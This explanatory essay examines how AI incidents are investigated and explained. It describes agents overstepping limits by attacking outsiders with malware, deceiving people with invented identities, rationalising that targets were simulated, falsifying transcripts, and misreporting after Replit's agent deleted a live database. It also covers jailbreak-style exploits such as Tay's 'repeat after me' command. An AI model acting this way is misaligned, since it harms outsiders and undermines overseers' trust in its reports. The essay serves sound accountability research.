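UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across ten runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

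| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 |

Internet access was deliberate in this case, and the institute's account mentions no false claim that it was blocked. Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders under another organization's setup, as one would expect if the tendency was in its weights. The false statement in Anthropic's prompts may have made the behavior worse, but Mythos 5 could evidently behave this way without it.

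The check is imperfect. The nine runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute also had its own configuration faults. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think the challenge had no solution within its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. No one had told the agents not to deceive people. The institute wrote that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the behavior to some degree.

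It was also unclear in August what Mythos 5 had understood. The institute called its evidence mixed. But Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, spoke of the model's "apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person", according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the count of nine out of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise concluded that alignment failures had contributed.

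*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a longer paper by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the institute's experiments. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the record so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

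After the researchers made about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

The placement of the statements may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement of fact stopped the original plan. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model saw, while the institute put its facts in a long summary, from which Mythos 5 could go on acting for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's experiment with the scope reminder had already shown that such a message quickly loses its effect. In the institute's experiment, one prohibition also had far more effect than 16 facts, which supports Anthropic's advice to write limits as instructions.

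Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often cited it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments always favored continuing the attack. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, which makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

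The researchers then built 100 simulated challenges to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or less. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often than the older ones that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't say whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at noticing a test.

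Both organizations arranged for METR to review their incidents independently, but METR doesn't appear to have published findings on either yet. In October it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Until METR's findings appear, the most independent evidence comes from the institute, which was reporting on its own test. Google and Meta have also reported that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

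### The search for a cause in training

If the tendency was in Mythos 5's weights, something in training should explain it. Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Anthropic first searched its reinforcement learning records for milder cases, in which a model recognized a rule and then reasoned its way around it. The share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic took this as a sign that training didn't directly reward the reasoning. But it could still have raised scores on some tasks while the overall share fell, and the company didn't report comparing the scores of episodes with and without it, a comparison OpenAI did report for goblins.

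Behavior closer to the break-ins was rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which they were each time. In one, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket because it was in "a sandbox anyway". These cases were concentrated in computer tasks with flaws that sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

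Reward hacking is another possible cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can lead a model to carry out an attack. It doesn't explain Mythos 5's break-in, because the released version of Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in the same simulation.

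The most concrete finding concerns training exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these exercises and a second without them. Staff suspected the exercises of making the model lazy. The second version also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers dropping the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

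A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of such exercises. They then graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The median score was 6 for the midway version, 4 for the released Mythos 5, and 2 for the version with the extra exercises. Both finished versions started from the same weights and took the same tests, so the difference between them very likely came from training. However, the tendency was already strong at the midpoint, so the experiment shows a way to reduce it but not where it came from.

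## What people outside the company can find out

Anthropic could test an explanation of Mythos 5's behavior by training the model differently, which outsiders can't do. After most incidents, outsiders have only what users posted, what the company published and what they can get out of the public product. Some of this evidence can still help them tell one kind of cause from another.

### From screenshots to experiments

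The table runs from the least to the most useful evidence for separating causes.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and screenshots | What the system wrote in one conversation, if they are genuine | How often it writes such things |
| Dated posts | When a behavior began and ended | Which of several changes at that time mattered |
| Published or extracted system prompts | That an instruction fits the behavior | Whether the model also received hidden instructions |
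| Statistical checks of the model behind a service | That the service has changed or isn't running the advertised model | Whether the change caused the complaints |
| Comparison across products | That a fault appears in one product and not another | Whether the two products use the same weights |
| Tests through the API | That a different prompt or model version changes the behavior | What the product's own filters, search or tools contributed |

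A full transcript is much more useful than a screenshot, because it includes what the user asked. Readers of Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing could see that he had raised the subject of a shadow self.

Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations, since a cause can't come after its effect. For example, Grok's replies about Jewish executives appeared before the instructions that xAI blamed were restored.

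Even an authentic system prompt can mislead outsiders about the cause of an incident. People who compared ChatGPT's prompts during the flattery incident attributed the behavior to a line that OpenAI later said wasn't the cause. The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler weren't in the prompt it had published.

Statistical checks work best when the model's weights are public. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven gave measurably different answers. A company might have compressed the model to save money, for example, or changed a setting. Closed models such as ChatGPT have no public weights, so a tester needs answers collected before the suspected change for comparison.

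Outsiders got some of their best evidence about Claude Code's faults in spring 2026 by comparing products. The faults didn't affect programmers who used the same models through the API. A similar comparison was less conclusive for Grok, because its private and public versions may have had different weights.

Tests through the API come last in the table because they let an outsider change one thing while keeping another fixed. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared GPT-4's March and June versions on the same prompts. The New York Times did roughly the reverse, changing the prompts by running Grok under a series of old ones.

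These tests need many repetitions to detect rare faults. If Grok gave a Nazi answer to a question 1% of the time, a tester who asked it 300 times would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such answer (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A 1% rate is therefore hard to rule out, and a bot that wrote 100,000 replies a day at that rate would produce 1,000 bad ones.

Even the best of these methods can usually only locate a fault in the weights. Finding the data or reward that caused it requires the developer's training records, which outsiders can't see unless the developer publishes them, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3.

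### Asking the chatbot why

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. When he asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries came back empty, and many headlines used the word.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, which suggests that he saw the agent's access as at least part of the problem.

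A language model produces an explanation of its behavior as it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It can read the earlier conversation but has no record of the computation that produced its replies. People who destroy something by accident often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could easily produce that word whatever had happened inside it. The log of the agent's commands is better evidence because it at least shows what the agent did and in what order.

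Some of Grok's statements in May 2025 reported an instruction, and others explained why someone had given it. Reports of an instruction are better evidence, because the instruction may be in the text the model is given, where the model can copy it. They are stronger still if several users independently get the same wording without suggesting it, before the news has covered the story. By that standard, Grok's unprompted remark that it had been "instructed" is better evidence than the detailed accounts it gave once people were discussing the fault, or its conflicting explanations in July.

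Researchers have measured how often models leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sets of multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but they justified the choice on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern. The paper also tested other biases, and across all its tests accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

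Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions they gave the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 in 2026 suggests that the problem remains.

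A chain of thought is more useful than an explanation given afterward, because the model writes it before acting and before anyone has questioned the action. Ezell and colleagues include it in the evidence an investigator should have, but warn that it doesn't always match the reasoning behind the action. Outsiders rarely see it in full.

### How incident databases record causes

Several public databases collect AI incidents, and some classify their causes. The AI Incident Database uses a method by Pittaras and McGregor (2022) called Goals, Methods and Failures. For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. The annotator marks each entry as known or potential and can attach the passage that supports it.

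This distinction is useful because news reports seldom establish a technical cause, and it lets an annotator record a plausible failure without presenting it as fact. But it doesn't settle how to record a company's own explanation. If an annotator marks xAI's restored instructions as the known cause of Grok's posts about Hitler, the database will present xAI's untested account as fact.

The categories are also broad. Ezell and colleagues describe an entry for a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias", which could cover a skewed collection of text or bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Those problems would need different fixes. They also cite Paeth and colleagues (2025), who argue that a coarse classification could assign the same harm and technical cause to two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle,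 even though it braked unexpectedly in one and misread a stop sign in the other.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, based on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal, but it doesn't cover causes. Most of the cases date from before the Hugging Face break-in. METR found 24 of them in public documents, with 21 coming from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more often, but it's more likely that Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail to include. Counting the entries by company would therefore make companies that disclose more look worse.

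The information a database needs depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven dimensions in designing a reporting system. Newspapers can be enough for a list of harms by industry, but not for a list of causes.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues recommend three kinds of information for investigations of AI agents. Activity logs contain all of the model's inputs and outputs, including web pages, reasoning and actions, as well as those of the software around it. System documentation covers the exact version of the model, its settings, how the developer trained it and what has changed since the last version. Tool information covers what the agent could access, how it got that access and what errors it encountered.

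Almost every unresolved question about the earlier incidents could be answered from one of these records. A change log would show whether xAI's improvement of July 4, 2025 was a new model or a new prompt. Bing's logs would show whether the chatbot had just read an article about itself when it became hostile to a user.

Some of this information is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose including a redacted version in the incident report and having the developer keep the rest for investigators. For serious incidents, investigators might also need access to the same version of the model in the same software environment so they can try to reproduce the incident.

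Records disappear quickly, though. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies. It had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. People rediscovered the November 2022 complaint about Bing's predecessor nearly three months after the conversation, when the original log would already have been gone under a 30-day limit.

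### Six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal. Companies would log incidents systematically, and outside researchers would lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, look for the training that reinforced the behavior, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

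METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. The two sides agreed on terms on July 29 and planned for two days on site. OpenAI then invited the three investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
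| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data (helpful for deeper investigations) | None |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either.

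OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and their later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

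The evidence improved with each visit. At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was bound to contain many attackers and few agents that stayed out. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. To check whether any were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

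The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, an unusual weakness in the evidence. The cases the investigators found were easy to recognize, but their automated search missed some they knew about from other work, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. They found no sign of larger or subtler falsification, but acknowledged that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. Investigators who rely on activity logs now also have to consider whether the agent could have altered them.

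Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an agent described another agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent reviewed this description and suggested that it might have overstated the problem.

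OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, except the basic scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had noted.

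Critics thought these terms were far too restrictive. They objected to the size of the team, the short period it covered and the use of a participating model to analyze the evidence. Some argued that no other industry would call an inquiry independent if the company under investigation could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. They wanted access closer to what the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

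METR viewed the exercise more favorably. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it "sets an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

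That disclosure supports the critics' main point, since investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be gentle. But the report did depart from OpenAI's account by giving a different motive for most of the agents. The limits on scope probably did more harm than the redactions, because they kept the investigators from examining training at all.

A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge it for themselves. Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, though it didn't include the prompts or code used in the analysis. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the investigators, and makes it harder for a company to choose lenient ones.

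### Later terms at Anthropic

Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover evidence that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the overlooked records of the fourth break-in while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have varied. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of its August risk report, Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

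Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not an incident, but readers of an incident report under similar terms would have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they couldn't see.

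All of this is voluntary. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that have outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not require reports of anything less serious. ChatGPT's goblins and the decline in Claude Code would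 almost certainly not count as serious incidents.

The duty to explain causes is in a code of practice that accompanies the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report under the code must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the code that contains these rules. But signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

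These reports go to the regulator, so the public may never read the analysis. While the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU hadn't said how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does expect companies to track relevant information before an incident, because the evidence is often lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

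The break-ins of 2026 were the first real test of these rules, and lawyers disagreed about which incidents the rules covered. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents might not be. Hennis (2026) questioned in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* whether the Act had required the report OpenAI filed. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

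The AI Office can also question companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins after finding the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Such requests could uncover facts that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded, but the office doesn't have to publish what it learns.

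California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires much less. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to give a cause.

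The California definition is also narrow. It covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the provision on deception. OpenAI could dispute that, since the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

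Prosecutors and regulators have also opened inquiries into Grok under laws that have little to do with explaining models. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to an existing criminal investigation of X. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people at users' request, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations under their online-safety laws. These authorities can demand internal documents, so they are better placed than any journalist to learn what xAI changed and when. However, the Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of using Grok, and it could find X at fault without deciding whether Grok's weights or its instructions were the cause.

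## What developers gain and lose by each explanation

Outsiders rarely see the records behind an incident, so a developer's first explanation often stands for weeks, and sometimes permanently. The developer also has an interest in which explanation people believe.

A configuration fault sounds small because the company can delete a bad instruction the same day, and customers who use the same model elsewhere have little reason to worry. A training fault is worse news because other products may run on the same weights and retraining takes time. Blaming a capability limit gives customers a reason to be patient, since the next model may do better, but it also means admitting that the company released something that couldn't do the job. Blaming users moves the responsibility outside the company.

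OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in was unusual because it advertised the product while explaining a failure. It mostly described very capable models that had become too focused on a test.

### How people assign blame

In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), the communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs sorted crises by how much responsibility the public is likely to assign. People blame an organization least when it looks like a victim, for example when someone tampers with its product. They blame it somewhat more for technical accidents, and most for misconduct or human error that it could have prevented. Coombs advises that an excuse may be enough for an accident, but that a preventable crisis calls for an apology or compensation. People also assign more blame to an organization that has had similar crises before. By this theory, blaming an employee's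 unauthorized edit helped xAI less in May 2025 than it had in February, because the May incident was the second in three months.

Ma and Zhan (2016) pooled 35 studies of Coombs's theory. The more responsible people held an organization, the worse they thought of it (a correlation of -0.54). Following Coombs's advice about how to respond had a weaker association with reputation (0.23). This suggests that a company gains more by convincing people it wasn't responsible than by choosing the right kind of apology.

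Blaming the software can also help the developer. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found in experiments that people judged a brand less harshly for an algorithm's mistake than for a person's. But the advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed human or used machine learning. Chatbots seem human and use machine learning, so blaming the AI probably protects their developers less than blaming a faulty spreadsheet would protect a bank.

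Companies in general seem to favor flattering explanations. Bettman and Weitz (1983) found that, in letters to shareholders, companies attributed bad results to outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they did good results.

### What a court might make of it

The explanations may rank differently under the law. American product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, in which a product departs from its intended design, from a design defect, in which the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A company that says a stray update gave its chatbot the wrong instructions is describing something close to a manufacturing defect. A badly chosen reward looks more like a design defect, which can be harder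 to prove.

Courts haven't settled how these categories apply to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The judge treated its app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself. American law also often holds sellers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, so blaming users is a weaker defense in court than in public statements.

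Explaining an incident candidly can also create legal risk. In the United States, plaintiffs generally can't cite a later repair as proof that a product was defective, but several courts have admitted the investigation that led to the repair. A cautious lawyer might therefore support fixing the problem but object to a postmortem. Vague explanations may become riskier in Europe, where a new directive covers software in products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose evidence as ordered.

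### Tay and the coordinated attack

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and several messaging apps on March 23, 2016. It suspended the bot within a day, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler. In its first statement, Microsoft described the bad replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it", as reported in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

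In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (March 25, 2016), Microsoft apologized and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. It also admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for that attack. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph suggested that Microsoft's strategy would be to present the affair as a well-meaning experiment.

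The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) found good evidence of an organized effort to provoke Tay in posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users there began at 11:00 and had little success for several hours. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, another user posted instructions.

A blogger at first believed that phrases users told Tay to repeat had entered its vocabulary. He or she then searched for later uses of them, found none and withdrew the claim, which undermines the popular story that Tay learned racism from Twitter. The Verge likewise found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, though some were not. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, without being told to repeat anything, that Gervais had learned totalitarianism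 from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

Microsoft was right that people attacked Tay, but the attackers didn't build the command they used. Exploring Possibility Space argued that the root cause was poor quality control, because a developer had probably added the command for testing and nobody had removed it. The blogger acknowledged that this was a guess, made without access to Tay's code. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the game developer Zoë Quinn made the broader criticism that Microsoft should have planned for abuse. Microsoft's next bot, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion, so the company evidently thought it could prevent at least some of the trouble by design.

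Many people were ready to blame Tay's users anyway. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how people talked about Tay, found that some saw the bot as a victim of Twitter's users and others saw it as a threat.

### Grok's praise of Musk, November 2025

In November 2025, Grok began telling people that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

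Some users were trying to get ridiculous answers. Salon (2025) reported that the questions soon became vulgar and increasingly ludicrous. That could explain the most embarrassing replies, but not the ones that started the trend. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* cites a user who asked whether James or Musk was more fit. According to The Daily Beast, many of the prompts were open-ended.

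Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that the behavior roughly coincided with the release of Grok 4.1 a few days earlier. The update could have changed the weights or the prompt, so the timing doesn't identify the cause. The weights are a plausible cause, though, because xAI had acknowledged in July that stopping Grok 4 from consulting Musk's opinions required a fix to the model.

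Anyone with access to both versions could have tested Musk's claim by asking each the same plain questions about Musk and about other rich businesspeople. If only the new version gave the praise, and only to Musk, users' clever prompting would explain very little of it. Musk offered no such comparison. xAI deleted many of the replies and answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

### Sexualized images of real people

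Musk and xAI blamed users for Grok's next scandal, and this explanation had more truth in it. Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, and by January people were using it to make sexualized pictures of real women without their consent, and some of children. Musk warned that anyone using Grok this way would "suffer consequences". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, still attributed the images to "bad actors" in November 2026.

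Users did request these pictures, and some of them committed serious crimes. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that many people misused the company's services, but not how many had to defeat a safeguard to do it. Misuse on that scale is also easier to foresee than a few isolated cases.

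The filing comes from a lawsuit that xAI brought in July 2026 against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man. The company says he engineered prompts to get around Grok's protections, and it wants him to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was believed to be the first time an AI company had sued a user over its system's output. At the same time, xAI was defending itself in several courts against people who said the developer was responsible.

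Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, arguing that the weak safeguards were a choice. Virginia's complaint says that Grok's published system prompt included the instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is underage. The prompt is the best evidence of a configuration cause because outsiders could read it, though it doesn't show how much those lines contributed. The company had also marketed a "spicy" mode. After the backlash, it limited image generation to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". Techdirt noted that Musk had joined the trend by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini.

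Other allegations would be more damaging if a court accepted them. New Mexico sued on December 1, alleging that employees, testers and users had warned the company. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) noted that the state's announcement didn't say whether the warnings came before the launch, which would suggest a deliberate risk, or after it, which would suggest a slow response. Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges Grok was prone to making such material "even unprompted", which users could hardly be blamed for. A proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* gives training as a cause, alleging that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok.

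Some lawmakers have made it less important whether users are to blame. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 penalizes the companies behind tools that make nude images, and xAI failed to block it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

### Do companies choose the cheapest explanation?

If companies chose an explanation only because it was the least damaging to them, they would usually blame users, outside material or a configuration fault first, and admit a training fault only under pressure. The table gives the first public explanation from each company or its staff.

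| Incident | First explanation | What it spared the company | Revised later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users' behavior | Questions about design and testing | Partly: an attack, plus an oversight |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long sessions and users' tone | Questions about training and the early launch | No |
| "Lazy" GPT-4, 2023 | No recent model update; cause unknown | Admitting that a change had made it worse | Partly: a new model version to reduce it |
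| ChatGPT's gibberish, 2024 | Faulty serving software | Doubts about the model | No |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Badly applied "tuning" | Doubts about its other AI models | No |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Odd questions, poor sources, fake screenshots | Doubts about whether the model could spot a joke | No |
| Grok ignoring sources, February 2025 | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Blame for Musk | No |
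| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | The system prompt | Doubts about training | Yes: training |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | An unauthorized prompt edit | Doubts about the model | No |
| Grok on Hitler, July 2025 | Training that "could be improved" | Saying what had changed | Yes: users, then old instructions |
| Claude's decline, 2025 | Infrastructure bugs | Suspicion of deliberate downgrading | Only to add a third bug |
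| Grok's praise of Musk, November 2025 | Adversarial prompting | Doubts about the new version | No |
| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Users' misconduct | Blame for weak safeguards | No |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Three product changes | Doubts about the model | No |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2026 | A training reward | Little | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Capable, overfocused models and an unknown flaw | Blame for training and missed warnings | Yes: both added |
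| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | A false prompt and an open connection | Doubts about the model's alignment | Yes: misaligned behavior |

We can learn little about developers' motives by counting explanations, because a company whose servers had failed would blame its servers whether it was honest or not. Only the goblin case began with a clear and specific training cause, which seems to fit the prediction. But several of the explanations that do developers little harm were well supported, especially those for Claude Code and the 2025 serving bugs.

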